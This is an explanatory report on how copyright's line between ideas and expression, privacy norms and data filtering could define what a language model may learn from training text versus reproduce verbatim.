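# Specifying which training content a language model should abstract and which it should never reproduce

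## The problem and the ideas behind it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, much of it under copyright. From a given text, the model may learn content, such as the year a treaty ended a war or how a sonnet works. It may also learn the wording closely enough to reproduce whole paragraphs later. Developers generally want the model to learn the content but not most of the wording. The standard training method doesn't separate the two, and someone has to write down the difference before anyone can train for it. Copyright law has long made a version of this distinction.

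### One training signal, two kinds of learning

Text goes into the model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position in a training text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program checks how much went to the token that comes next in the text. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that turn an input into an output, to make that token a little more probable next time. The US Copyright Office, quoted in HHR Art Law (2025), describes the measure of performance as "how well the model predicts each next token".

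That score doesn't depend on why a prediction was right. Knowing the capital of France helps a model complete "The capital of France is" and any other phrasing of the same fact. At the fortieth word of a chapter in a novel, a dozen different words would fit. General knowledge narrows the choice, but the model has to know the author's sentence to determine which word comes next. Both sorts of knowledge raise the score, so training rewards both. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay written for lawyers, gives a small example. A model with fairy tales in its training data will probably continue "once upon a" with "time". If the data also includes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", some of the probability goes to "midnight".

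AI companies defending copyright suits often say their models learn "patterns" or "statistical correlations", which suggests that the models don't keep the wording. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a pattern can be as abstract or as specific as you like. One pattern is that every frame of 4K video is 3,840 pixels wide. Another is that "regarded" follows "widely" in the opening of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, and a model that learns enough word-to-word patterns like this contains the whole book.

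A little arithmetic shows how much certainty this takes. The probability that a model prints a particular continuation $y$ of $\ell$ tokens after a prompt $p$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the continuation that come before position $t$. Suppose the model gives each correct token a probability of one half, a confident guess for ordinary prose. A fifty-token passage then comes out word for word about once in a quadrillion tries. At 0.99 per token it comes out about 60 times in a hundred. Merely writing well in an author's style gets a model nowhere near the second figure.

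### Memorisation and its neighbours

Four terms keep apart things that people often run together.

- *Memorisation* is a property of the model: someone could recover a specific training text from it, exactly or nearly so. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.
- *Generalisation* is learning patterns or facts that the model can use on text it has not seen. After training on many reports of road closures, a model can write a sensible report about a road that never existed.
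- *Extraction* is deliberately getting a model to output memorised training text. A researcher types in the first page of a novel to find out whether the model will print the second, and it does.
- *Regurgitation* is a model's output of memorised training text, whether or not the user wanted it. Someone asks for a bedtime story about a young wizard and gets a page of J. K. Rowling.

The Harry Potter case comes from *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), which reproduces part of an earlier experiment that extracted the entire book, more than 300 pages, from the model nearly verbatim. Cooper describes memorisation as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. A model can't regurgitate what it has not memorised, but it may have memorised a good deal that no known prompt can extract.

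That point underlies a dispute over the lawsuit the *New York Times* filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The *Times* showed GPT-4 continuing its articles for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. OpenAI called the prompting misuse and said it was nothing like typical use. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a user's intentions cannot put an article into a model. I find this hard to dispute as a claim about the weights, though how often ordinary users would encounter such output is a separate, empirical question.

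Researchers cannot read memorised text directly from a model's weights, so they infer memorisation from its output. Short matches are weak evidence, because a model might produce "two cups on the table" simply because it is ordinary English. Cooper gives the field's usual minimum as 50 tokens, roughly 37 words. Even a long match can occur without memorisation, since a capable chatbot will repeat any passage that the user pastes in with the words "repeat after me". Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tried that request on the open model OLMo 2 32B Instruct, with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it. The success rates were equal, so the test could not detect memorisation. They propose checking instead whether the model gives a training text a higher probability than it gives comparable text it never saw.

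Whether a model memorised or generalised is not a reliable guide to whether its output raises a copyright problem. Cooper and Grimmelmann reproduce AI-generated pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. No such picture existed before, so the model generalised, but the character is plainly recognisable and may still raise a copyright problem. Conversely, ChatGPT has regurgitated the alphabetical list of the fifty US states, which nobody owns. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement.

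The list of states also shows why "memorise nothing" would be a poor instruction, since a model that inserts West Dakota has made a mistake. Some theoretical work suggests that learning certain tasks requires a degree of memorisation, though Haviv and colleagues point out that such results show that some information stays in the model without showing which. Developers need a way to sort the content a model should be able to reproduce from the content it should not. They have legal reasons to prevent it from reproducing novels and newspaper articles. They also have privacy reasons to limit reproduction, and these motivated most of the early research on memorisation in generative models.

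### The line in copyright law

Copyright protects expression, meaning an author's particular wording, arrangement and creative detail. It does not protect ideas, a term used here to include facts, methods, systems and principles. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery" from protection, whatever form the author gives it. A reader of a history book may therefore retell its events in new words but generally may not publish its paragraphs. Courts have tests for separating ideas from expression in a particular work, and where the line falls varies with the kind of work.

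### What a specification has to settle

In this report, a specification describes how a model should treat each kind of training content, precisely enough to train and test the model against it. "Respect copyright" is too vague. A usable rule has to identify the content it covers and the behaviour it requires, such as explaining the content freely, quoting it exactly or saying nothing about it.

A specification also has to say where it applies. Haviv and colleagues distinguish copies that developers make while preparing and running the training, copies held inside the finished model, and copies that appear in its outputs. If a rule against reproducing novels applied to the training data, it could mean leaving novels out, and the model would lose whatever it might have learned from them about plot or dialogue. If the rule applied to the weights, it would require a model from which nobody could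 recover the novels. If it applied only to outputs, a filter might be enough, even with every page still in the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this arrangement to Google Books, which stores complete scans but shows searchers only snippets and permanently withholds one complete page in ten.

Four short invented texts make these choices concrete.

- A news report: "The county closed the Calder Street bridge on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in two steel girders. Repairs will take about six weeks." This is mostly fact, and a model could be useful by passing the facts on.
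- A passage from a novel in copyright: "Ida kept her husband's letters in the flour bin, on the theory that grief, like weevils, would show itself when she baked." This is mostly expression. Reduce it to "a widow hides some letters" and little remains.
- A standard software licence: "You may copy, change and share this program, provided that every copy carries this notice in full." A programmer who asks for the licence needs these exact words, because a paraphrase could change the terms.
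- A private person's medical letter: "Dear Mr Hollis, Your blood test of 4 March confirms type 1 diabetes. Please start insulin on Monday." Here rewording is no help, since the harm lies in the facts.

### Why look to law

The companies that build models currently write most of the rules for them, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue that this work has generally overlooked law. They use "alignment" to mean both deciding how an AI system should act and getting it to act that way, and they see three uses for law in it. The content of legal rules can serve as a target, methods of legal interpretation can guide a system where its instructions are unclear, and legal structures such as the duties an agent owes a principal can be a model for relations between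 people and AI systems. Using the copyright line as a specification is mainly an example of the first use.

Kolt and colleagues defend legal alignment partly on grounds of legitimacy. In a democracy, legislatures and courts make law through public procedures that people can challenge, whereas a company's choice of principles is often opaque. Law is also more concrete than most company documents, because courts have had to apply it to actual disputes. A legal doctrine may come with decades of cases, while an instruction such as "uphold fairness" comes with a handful of examples. The law also changes when legislators amend a statute or judges reinterpret it, although Kolt and colleagues concede that it often lags behind technology. They call legal alignment a "lower bound" to combine with other approaches.

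They also distinguish legal alignment, which concerns the design of the system, from regulation, which puts duties on the companies that make or use AI. One of their examples is an AI system that respects copyright when building a website, whether or not copyright law applies to the system. By the same reasoning, a developer could adopt the line between ideas and expression as a design rule even after winning a lawsuit over its training data. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, writes that earlier work mostly treated law as an umpire that calls fouls, but that law could also be a coach, with statutes and cases as material that a machine can learn from.

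Boeglin also lists the likely objections, including that law is flawed, incomplete and human-centric. The last objection is especially strong here, because treating a model like a human actor gives fairly clear guidance about the website but much less about the weights. A person does not infringe copyright by memorizing a novel, and lawmakers have had little reason to write rules about what people may remember.

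In *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a "structural" approach, which examines how developers built a model. Its aim is a model that learns and memorises only non-expressive facts and ideas. The usual approach, which they call "behavioral", compares a model's outputs with its training data and looks for too much similarity. They give two reasons for looking past outputs. First, substantial similarity, the US legal test of whether one work takes too much protected expression from another, is hard to turn into an algorithm. Second, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so the right prompt can make it produce anything. The second reason is weaker, because a comparison with unseen text, of the kind Cooper and Swanberg's group propose, can distinguish a memorised passage from one that a prompt has merely forced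 out.

The structural aim is close to a one-sentence copyright specification, but Wei and colleagues measure something narrower. They define fair learning as "a training regime that does not substantially increase the memorization of copyrighted data", and apply the definition to Pythia, an open model. This tests whether particular training decisions increased memorisation, but not whether the memorised material was expression or fact. Wei and colleagues consider the two extremely difficult to separate, so their metrics count both and give an upper bound on memorised expression.

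## How copyright law separates ideas from expression

Courts have to separate facts from expression, whereas Wei and colleagues could count them together. When one author sues another, a judge or jury must decide which parts of the older work anyone may take. US courts have been refining a procedure for this since 1879. In the modern version, they describe the older work at several levels of detail, remove everything that nobody can own, and compare only what remains with the alleged copy.

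### The book and the system

In 1859 Charles Selden copyrighted a book about a new method of bookkeeping, with ruled forms attached. The forms let a bookkeeper see a whole day, week or month of entries on one page or two facing pages. Another man, Baker, sold account books on a similar plan with the columns arranged differently. After Selden's death the holder of his copyright sued Baker, arguing that nobody could use the system without using substantially the same forms, so the copyright must cover both the system and the forms.

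The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Baker v. Selden*, an opinion that WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, reproduces in full. Selden's copyright allowed him to stop people from reprinting his explanation, but not from using his bookkeeping method. To control use of the method, he needed a patent, which the government grants only after examining whether an invention is new. Justice Bradley wrote that giving an author the same monopoly without an examination "would be a surprise and a fraud upon the public".

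The forms were harder to decide on, because they were printed in Selden's own book. Bradley reasoned that if people must use certain lines and headings to practise a method, the public may use them for that purpose, but not publish them in other works that explain the same method. A shopkeeper could rule Selden's columns in a ledger, while the author of a rival textbook who copied his illustrations might infringe. This distinction makes it difficult to label a training text once, before knowing what users will do with it.

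Congress put the principle into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act of 1976. According to the House committee report printed with the statute in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, "literary works" need no literary merit and include catalogues, directories and computer programs. The exclusion of ideas therefore applies to a phone book as well as a novel. Neither *Baker* nor the statute gives a method for finding the ideas in a particular text. The judges in a later software case wrote that *Baker* offered "scant guidance" on this, in an opinion published by Digital Law Online.

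### A ladder of abstractions

The method came from a dispute over two comedies about feuding families. Anne Nichols, who wrote the play *Abie's Irish Rose*, sued Universal over its film *The Cohens and the Kellys*. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (Hand, 1930), the appeals judge Learned Hand wrote that copyright must cover more than the exact words, since otherwise a plagiarist "would escape by immaterial variations". But a court that looks past the words has to choose how far to look. Hand observed that for any work "a great number of patterns of increasing generality will fit equally well". One can summarise a play scene by scene, by its plot, in a sentence, or perhaps by little more than its title. Protection stops somewhere along this series, because otherwise the playwright would own her ideas.

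Hand then looked for the most detailed description that fitted both works. In each, a Jewish father falls out with an Irish one, their children marry and have babies, and the two men eventually make peace. Anything more specific fitted only one of them, so Universal won. In the play, the fathers fight over religion and make peace through affection for the grandchildren. Religion plays no part in the film, where they make peace after one father gives up a fortune that really belongs to the other.

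Courts analyze characters the same way, and a less developed character gets less protection. Hand wrote that if *Twelfth Night* were in copyright, a close enough imitation of Sir Toby Belch might infringe, but any writer could put a riotous, drunken knight in a household.

Nichols had also submitted a chart of the four main characters and the emotions each one shows, to prove that the works were similar, but Hand dismissed it. Both Jewish fathers feel "love", but one is devoted to his son throughout, while the other is only overcome once by his daughter's distress. Almost any two family comedies will match if the description is vague enough. A developer who compares texts by their summaries or topic labels risks the same kind of false match.

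### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, made Hand's series the first step of a fuller test. Claude Arney, a programmer, had left Computer Associates for Altai, taken source code with him, and used it in about 30 per cent of an Altai program. After Computer Associates sued, Altai locked away Arney's copy and had eight programmers who had not worked on the earlier version rewrite the program from a description of the services it needed from the computer's operating system. Altai accepted liability for the first version. The appeal concerned the rewritten version, which contained none of the copied code but, according to Computer Associates, still had the same structure.

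An earlier court, in *Whelan v. Jaslow*, had used a simpler rule for software, treating a program's overall purpose as its idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. The court identified the idea of a program used by dental laboratories as "the efficient management of a dental laboratory", which left nearly everything else protected. The Second Circuit rejected this rule because a program contains many ideas, at least one for each subroutine. A chapter of history may likewise contain hundreds of facts and several arguments, so asking a model to keep "the idea" of a text would repeat the mistake in *Whelan*.

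The Second Circuit recommended three steps instead.

1. *Abstraction.* The court describes the work at each level, from the individual instructions up to the program's ultimate function.
2. *Filtration.* At every level, the court removes ideas, elements that efficiency or outside constraints dictated, and material already in the public domain, meaning free for anyone to use.
3. *Comparison.* The court checks whether the defendant copied any of the remaining expression, which the opinion calls the "golden nugget", and how important the copied part was to the whole work.

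On this approach the court upheld the ruling that Altai's rewritten program did not infringe.

*Altai* concerned software, but courts have since applied its test to other kinds of work. *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022), which proposes a way to calculate similarity once a court has done the filtering, reports that the Tenth Circuit uses the *Altai* test for all copyright cases. The Sixth Circuit uses it with a slight variation. Several other circuits rely on an "ordinary observer" test, which depends more on a lay reader's impression. Anyone writing a specification from US law therefore has to choose among tests, and *Altai* is attractive mainly because its filtering decisions can be written down one by one.

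Two filters matter most. One, called merger, grew out of the forms in *Baker*. When there are very few ways to express an idea, or essentially only one, the wording merges with the idea and copyright doesn't protect it. The Second Circuit applied this to efficient code, since there may be many ways to write a routine but only one or two good ones. It also reasoned that programmers who all want efficient code will often arrive at the same design independently, so a match between two programs is weak evidence of copying. Memorisation researchers face nearly the same problem when a model outputs a phrase that anybody might have written.

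The other filter removes stock elements that a subject or genre practically requires, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*. The Second Circuit's example was an earlier case about the *Hindenburg* airship disaster. Two accounts of it could both include German beer halls and "Heil Hitler" greetings without infringement, because such scenes are standard in stories set in Nazi Germany. In software, the equivalents include elements dictated by hardware limits, compatibility with other programs or common programming practice.

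Courts disagree about how completely to remove stock elements. *Altai* filters them out before the comparison. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, says in its jury guidance, *17.19 Substantial Similarity*, that standard expression is still protected against "virtually identical" copying. A model specification based on *Altai* could therefore let a model reproduce a stock passage verbatim, while one based on the Ninth Circuit's guidance could let it use the convention but would still require the model to use its own words.

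### Facts and originality

The leading case on copyright and facts, Feist v. Rural, concerned telephone directories. Feist, a publisher of regional directories, took listings from the white pages of Rural, a Kansas telephone company that had refused to license them. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to detect copying. Rural lost the case even though Feist had clearly copied its listings.

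O'Connor (1991), in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service*, wrote for the Supreme Court that copyright requires originality, meaning that the author created the work independently and with some creativity, though the amount needed is "extremely low". Facts are not original, however much effort went into finding them, because their discoverer did not create them. O'Connor's example is a census taker, who in a sense copies population figures from the world. The Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which some lower courts had treated copyright as a reward for the labour of collecting facts.

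A collection of facts can still be original in its selection or arrangement, though Rural's alphabetical list was not. An author can also own the original prose used to present facts. Others may copy the facts, O'Connor wrote, "but not the precise words used to present them". She gave the example of Gerald Ford's autobiography. Ford could not stop others from repeating the bare historical facts in it, but he could stop them from copying his "subjective descriptions and portraits of public figures". *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a lawsuit over the use of case summaries to train an AI system, also raised the question of how much originality a short factual text needs to qualify for copyright.

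*Feist* is probably the most useful of these decisions for a developer. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *17.4 Copyright* (2024), states the rule: "Only the expression of an idea or fact can be copyrighted." Much of what people want from a language model is factual, and under this rule the model may learn all of it, even from a single source whose publisher spent heavily to obtain it.

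### Thin and thick protection

How close a copy must be to infringe depends on how much of the work survives filtration. If little survives, protection is thin and prohibits only near-identical copying. If the author made many creative choices, protection is thick and extends to characters, plot and structure. Haviv and colleagues put news articles that mainly convey facts at the thin end and novels with well-developed characters at the thick end, where even heavy rewording may infringe.

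Genre is only a rough guide to how much protection a work gets, because courts look at how many choices were open to the author. In *Mattel v. MGA* (2010), a dispute over Bratz dolls, the Ninth Circuit held that the district court had given the dolls broader protection than their originality deserved. "Degas can't prohibit other artists from painting ballerinas," the court wrote, as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law. But in *Moonbug v. BabyBus* (2025), a dispute over the cartoon babies JJ and JoJo, the Ninth Circuit upheld broad, or "thick", protection. BabyBus had argued that there are few ways to show a cartoon baby in a happy family brushing their teeth. The judges thought a wide range of expression remained open, and noted that the jury had found the babies virtually identical in any case.

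A specification therefore needs to record how thickly a text is protected, not just whether it is. A thinly protected text needs a rule against repeating its wording, while a thickly protected one also needs a rule against non-literal copying, which takes plot, characters or structure without the words.

### The European versions

International trade law makes the same division. Article 9(2) of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, extends copyright to expressions and not to "ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such". WTO members, including the European Union, have to apply this rule.

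EU law protects an author's "own intellectual creation". The Court of Justice of the European Union applied that standard to short extracts in *Infopaq* (2009). Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, scanned newspaper articles and printed each search term with the five words before and after it. The Court held that single words are not protected, but that authors can show creativity in how they choose, order and combine them. An 11-word extract could therefore be protected if it met that standard, which was for the Danish court to decide. Memorisation tests usually count only matches of at least 50 tokens, which is roughly three times as long, so they could miss an extract that EU law protects.

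*SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) resembles *Baker*. Without access to the source code, World Programming studied how SAS's statistical software behaved, read its manuals, and wrote a competing program that could run the same scripts. The Court held that a program's functionality, programming language and data file formats are not protected expression of that program. It reasoned that protecting functionality would let companies monopolise ideas. Copying from the manuals could still infringe if it reproduced the author's creative expression.

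### Sorting two sample texts

The invented news report reads: "The county closed the Calder Street bridge on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in two steel girders. Repairs will take about six weeks." The passage from the novel reads: "Ida kept her husband's letters in the flour bin, on the theory that grief, like weevils, would show itself when she baked." The three *Altai* steps give very different results for the two passages.

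| Step | News report | Novel passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction, from general to exact | A road closes; a bridge closes for repairs; this bridge closes on this day for this reason; the 23 words | Grief; a widow hides letters; she hides them where she bakes, expecting grief to surface there; the 22 words |
| Filtered out as ideas or facts | The closure, the day, the cracks, the girders, the six weeks | The theme that grief returns; the fact that weevils infest flour |
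| Filtered out by merger | Phrases with few natural alternatives, such as "cracks in two steel girders" | Very little |
| Filtered out as stock | Giving the event first, then its cause, then how long it will last | A bereaved woman who keeps old letters |
| What remains | At most, the exact run of words | The wording; the comparison of grief with weevils; the flour bin and the reason for choosing it; Ida herself, if the novel develops her |
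| What comparison could catch | A near-identical copy, if anything | A near-identical copy or a close paraphrase |

Suppose a model writes, "Calder Street bridge is shut for roughly six weeks while crews fix two cracked girders." It has taken most of the facts and none of the protected wording. Suppose it then writes, "Ida hid the letters from her husband among the flour, reasoning that sorrow hatches like weevils and she would meet it on baking days." This sentence shares no more than two consecutive words with the novel, but the model has taken nearly everything that was left after filtration. A string-matching filter would pass both sentences. One borrowed sentence might be too small a part of a novel to infringe, since courts also weigh the importance of what the defendant took, but a chapter reworded this way would be much more serious.

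The procedure has to run on whole works as well as on passages, because the result can depend on the length of the text. Two plain sentences from a news report may contain no protected expression, but a full article would probably retain some, in its descriptions and in the reporter's selection and arrangement of material. A developer who filtered the article sentence by sentence might clear every sentence and so release the whole piece verbatim. In a novel, sentence-level filtering would miss the plot, which no single sentence contains.

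The Ninth Circuit recently sorted real journalism in much the same way. The heirs of Ehud Yonay, who wrote a 1983 magazine article about the US Navy's fighter school, sued Paramount over the 2022 film *Top Gun: Maverick*. In an opinion by Miller (2026), the court acknowledged some similarities between the article and the film but upheld judgment for Paramount. IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* reports that the court filtered out factual material about the school, stock scenes and high-level themes. According to IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment for Paramount* (2026), the court explained that facts stay free for anyone to use, so taking them from the article was no infringement.

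### Whether anyone can fix the boundary

Hand himself raised the main objection to using any of this as a specification. He wrote of the line between ideas and expression that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." Thirty years later, in *Peter Pan Fabrics v. Martin Weiner*, he still held that decisions must "inevitably be ad hoc". An engineer has little hope of training a model on a rule that the most influential American copyright judge of the century could not state.

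Hand argued in *Nichols* that the line still has to be drawn even if it looks arbitrary, and he found the case before him easy: "We have no question on which side of the line this case falls." *Learned Hand* (2018), a Marquette University Law School faculty blog post, argues that modern readers mistake his vagueness for despair. On this reading, Hand thought judges could decide such cases reliably by comparing the two works, even if they could not put the test into words.

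That defence helps judges more than developers, who need the rule stated in words. It is also hard to reconcile with the *Altai* test, which breaks a work into parts, because Hand wanted courts to rely on a spectator's impressions and hoped they would exclude expert witnesses. Scheffler and colleagues quote a harsher view from the legal scholar Stanfield, that the tests are "a means to explain a finding" reached in some other way, rather than a way to determine similarity.

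The ladder is useful even without a fixed cutoff because it orders content by level of detail. If a plot outline is unprotected, so is every vaguer summary of that plot. If copyright protects the outline, a more detailed retelling that includes it is at least as risky. People who disagree about the middle can still agree that the theme of grief is unprotected and that a chapter of original prose is protected. The ordering applies only to what survives filtration, since a merged sentence is unprotected even word for word. A developer could use the clear cases at both ends as training examples and choose a cautious default for the middle, though no court would have endorsed that default.

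Even clear cases can change over time. Haviv and colleagues point out that courts filter out a work's unprotected elements as of the date of the alleged infringement, so a once distinctive element can lose protection by becoming a genre convention or an industry standard. Their software example is *Google v. Oracle* (2021), which concerned the declarations that programmers use to call Java functions. The example is imperfect because the Supreme Court assumed that copyright covered the declarations and decided for Google on fair use, a separate defence. Protection can also grow, as when a character becomes more developed over a series. A label that was right when a developer assembled the training data may therefore be wrong by the time the model produces an output, so each label needs a date and someone to review it.

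## Content that the copyright line sorts wrongly

A model could follow the copyright line perfectly, with every label correct and up to date, and still do harm or fail its users. The line exists to promote new writing. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen et al., 2024) points out that copyright law is meant to encourage later authors to draw on the facts and ideas in protected works. That purpose gives a developer no reason to stop a model from revealing a fact or to make it quote accurately.

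### Facts about private people

The invented medical letter tells Mr Hollis that a blood test in March confirmed type 1 diabetes and that he should start insulin. Copyright law treats the diagnosis as a fact that anyone may repeat. Suppose a stranger asks a model about Mr Hollis, and it replies that he is diabetic and started insulin in March. The model has abstracted the letter, as the rule requires, but has revealed what he would most want to keep private. Any copyright in the letter's wording probably belongs to the doctor or the doctor's employer, so he couldn't rely on that either. Elkin-Koren and colleagues explain the general mismatch by noting that privacy protects content, while copyright protects expression.

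The main rival rule is contextual integrity, which Nissenbaum (2004) set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. It holds that information should flow only in ways that follow the norms of the setting where it was shared. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the condition under which the information passes, such as consent or confidentiality.

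The letter's sender is the doctor, its subject and recipient are both Mr Hollis, the information is a diagnosis, and the condition for sharing it is medical confidence. When a model tells a stranger about the diagnosis, the sender, recipient and condition change, while the subject and type of information stay the same. Wording isn't one of these five parameters, so paraphrasing the letter is as much a breach as copying it.

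Contextual integrity doesn't require secrecy. A doctor may properly send a patient's diagnosis to a pharmacist, and Nissenbaum accepts that public health officials may sometimes need patients' information against their wishes. She judges a norm partly by whether it serves the purpose of its setting. Patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's.

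Nissenbaum also rejects the argument that "public is public". Moving court records from paper files in a courthouse to the web changes who can get them and on what terms, even if every word stays the same. Brown, Lee and colleagues apply this to training data in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022). In one of their examples, a programmer posts a name, address and phone number as contact details on the code-sharing site GitHub. The details are public, but they were posted for a particular use. Brown, Lee and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for public use.

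That test gives nearly the opposite result from copyright. A novel, which copyright protects heavily, passes because its author wrote it for the public, while a private letter made up of bare facts fails even though copyright protects little of it. The test isn't sufficient by itself, because people sometimes publish another person's details to expose that person.

Turning contextual integrity into labels is the harder problem, because a developer can label a text before training but can't know who will receive the information until someone asks a question. The text also may not show who was entitled to the information. Brown and colleagues imagine Alice telling Bob about her divorce by text message. Deleting her messages from the training data doesn't remove the news, because Bob mentions it in his replies and in his messages to a third friend.

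In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) describe a related difficulty with user prompts. Designers of a single-purpose system can choose privacy rules to suit its fixed context, but a general-purpose chatbot handles grammar questions and medical worries in the same window. Ganesh and colleagues argue that no single privacy tool can serve all of such a chatbot's uses well.

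A developer also can't simply leave the judgement to the model. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) reports that a classifier reading models' internal activity could tell appropriate from inappropriate sharing almost perfectly, yet the models leaked private information in up to 42.5% of test scenarios. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), Ebead, Formanek and Leibo had language models play pairs of people exchanging messages, with one seeking the other's private information. The models holding the information shared it with people who had a right to know, but also with some who didn't. These tests concern information that a model receives during a conversation rather than in training, but they suggest that a model can recognise a norm without following it.

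For training data, a developer can use a cruder rule than the full theory. The model may learn from the letter that doctors treat type 1 diabetes with insulin, but it may not learn anything that connects the diagnosis to Mr Hollis. This is still abstraction, but the details the model must leave out are those that could identify him.

### Privacy harms without memorised text

Removing the letter from the training data wouldn't fully protect him. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue that privacy research has focused too much on memorisation. They sort incidents involving language models into five types, and only one is the regurgitation of training data. The others are leaks of users' chats by the provider, leaks by AI agents that handle private documents, inference of personal details from innocuous material, and the collection of details scattered across the web. In one of their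 examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. People often use their pets' names as answers to account-recovery questions.

Inference can expose a secret that no single text contains. Nissenbaum retells a story about a priest who mentions at a party that the first person to confess to him was a murderer. Another guest then greets the priest warmly and says he was his first confessor. Together, the two remarks reveal that the guest is a murderer, though neither does so alone. A model could similarly infer Mr Hollis's condition from a post about insulin pumps and a list of people at a clinic's fundraising run, even if his letter was not in its training data.

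Mireshghallah and Li used GPT-4.1 to classify 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 92% concerned training-data leakage or direct exposure of chats. Training data alone accounted for 48.4%, so the survey is stronger evidence of neglect of inference and aggregation than of a fixation on memorisation. They also consider verbatim regurgitation of pretraining data, the large collection used in the first and longest stage of training, an overrated threat. That is more plausible for a letter that appears once than for a famous novel. They take the risk more seriously in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts, often repeated and often supplied by users. A clinic that fine-tuned a model on its correspondence would have good reason to worry that the model might reproduce it.

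A specification for training content can keep the letter out of the weights, but limits on inference and web searches have to apply to the model's behaviour.

### Dangerous know-how

Copyright does not protect methods, which makes its rule even less suitable for hazardous technical knowledge. If a text explains how to make a weapon, the danger comes almost entirely from the method, so a model that explains it clearly in its own words can follow the copyright rule and still give dangerous instructions. The specification therefore has to require the model to withhold the method itself, at least once it is detailed enough to act on.

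Developers can try to keep such knowledge out of a model by filtering the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology texts that serve as a relatively harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version of the filter a small classifier reviewed some of them. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the removed material. On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject. The team observed no loss in their performance on unrelated subjects.

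The filtered models also resisted retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, far longer than models that had received only later safety training. But they could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could take advantage of this by connecting the model to a restricted database only for trusted users. Access would then depend on the recipient, much as it does under contextual integrity.

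A filter can also work on parts of a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of related biology. Their method skips individual medical tokens during training and trains on the rest of the document. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this damaged biology less than discarding whole documents did, and it worked better as models grew. An unfiltered model could match the medical performance of their largest token-filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

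Filtering delays relearning but doesn't rule it out. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that filtering selectively weakened the models, but modest retraining on the removed data restored most of the lost ability. Adding active suppression may help. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also trained the model, at intervals during pretraining, to predict such text badly. In a model with a billion weights, relearning took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

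None of this settles what to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and that it has high costs and makes classification errors. O'Brien and colleagues took an existing test as their target and left open which knowledge is acceptable. Their stricter filter removed more than 8% of the pretraining documents, which must have included a good deal of ordinary science. Filtering is also a poor substitute for a copyright rule, because it removes a subject, whereas a copyright rule is supposed to remove only the wording.

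### Texts that have to be exact

Many texts, like the invented software licence, lose their value when paraphrased. Lawyers need the exact words of a statute, readers want the actual poem, and a program won't run if it calls a function by a synonym for its name.

Existing doctrine explains some of these cases. Copyright expires, so a model may recite an old poem in full. Anyone may copy statutes in the United States, but in Britain they are under Crown copyright and people reuse them under a general licence. The merger doctrine fits a function name well, because there is only one way to call the function. Whether it covers a large collection of such names is less certain, and *Google v. Oracle* left that question open.

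Software licences can usually be copied because the copyright owner permits it. Merger is a weak argument for most of them, since a lawyer could draft the same permissions in many ways, and most are too recent for their copyright to have expired. The GNU General Public License, a widely used free-software licence, opens by allowing everyone to distribute verbatim copies of the licence document but not to change it, which is nearly the opposite of a rule that favours paraphrase.

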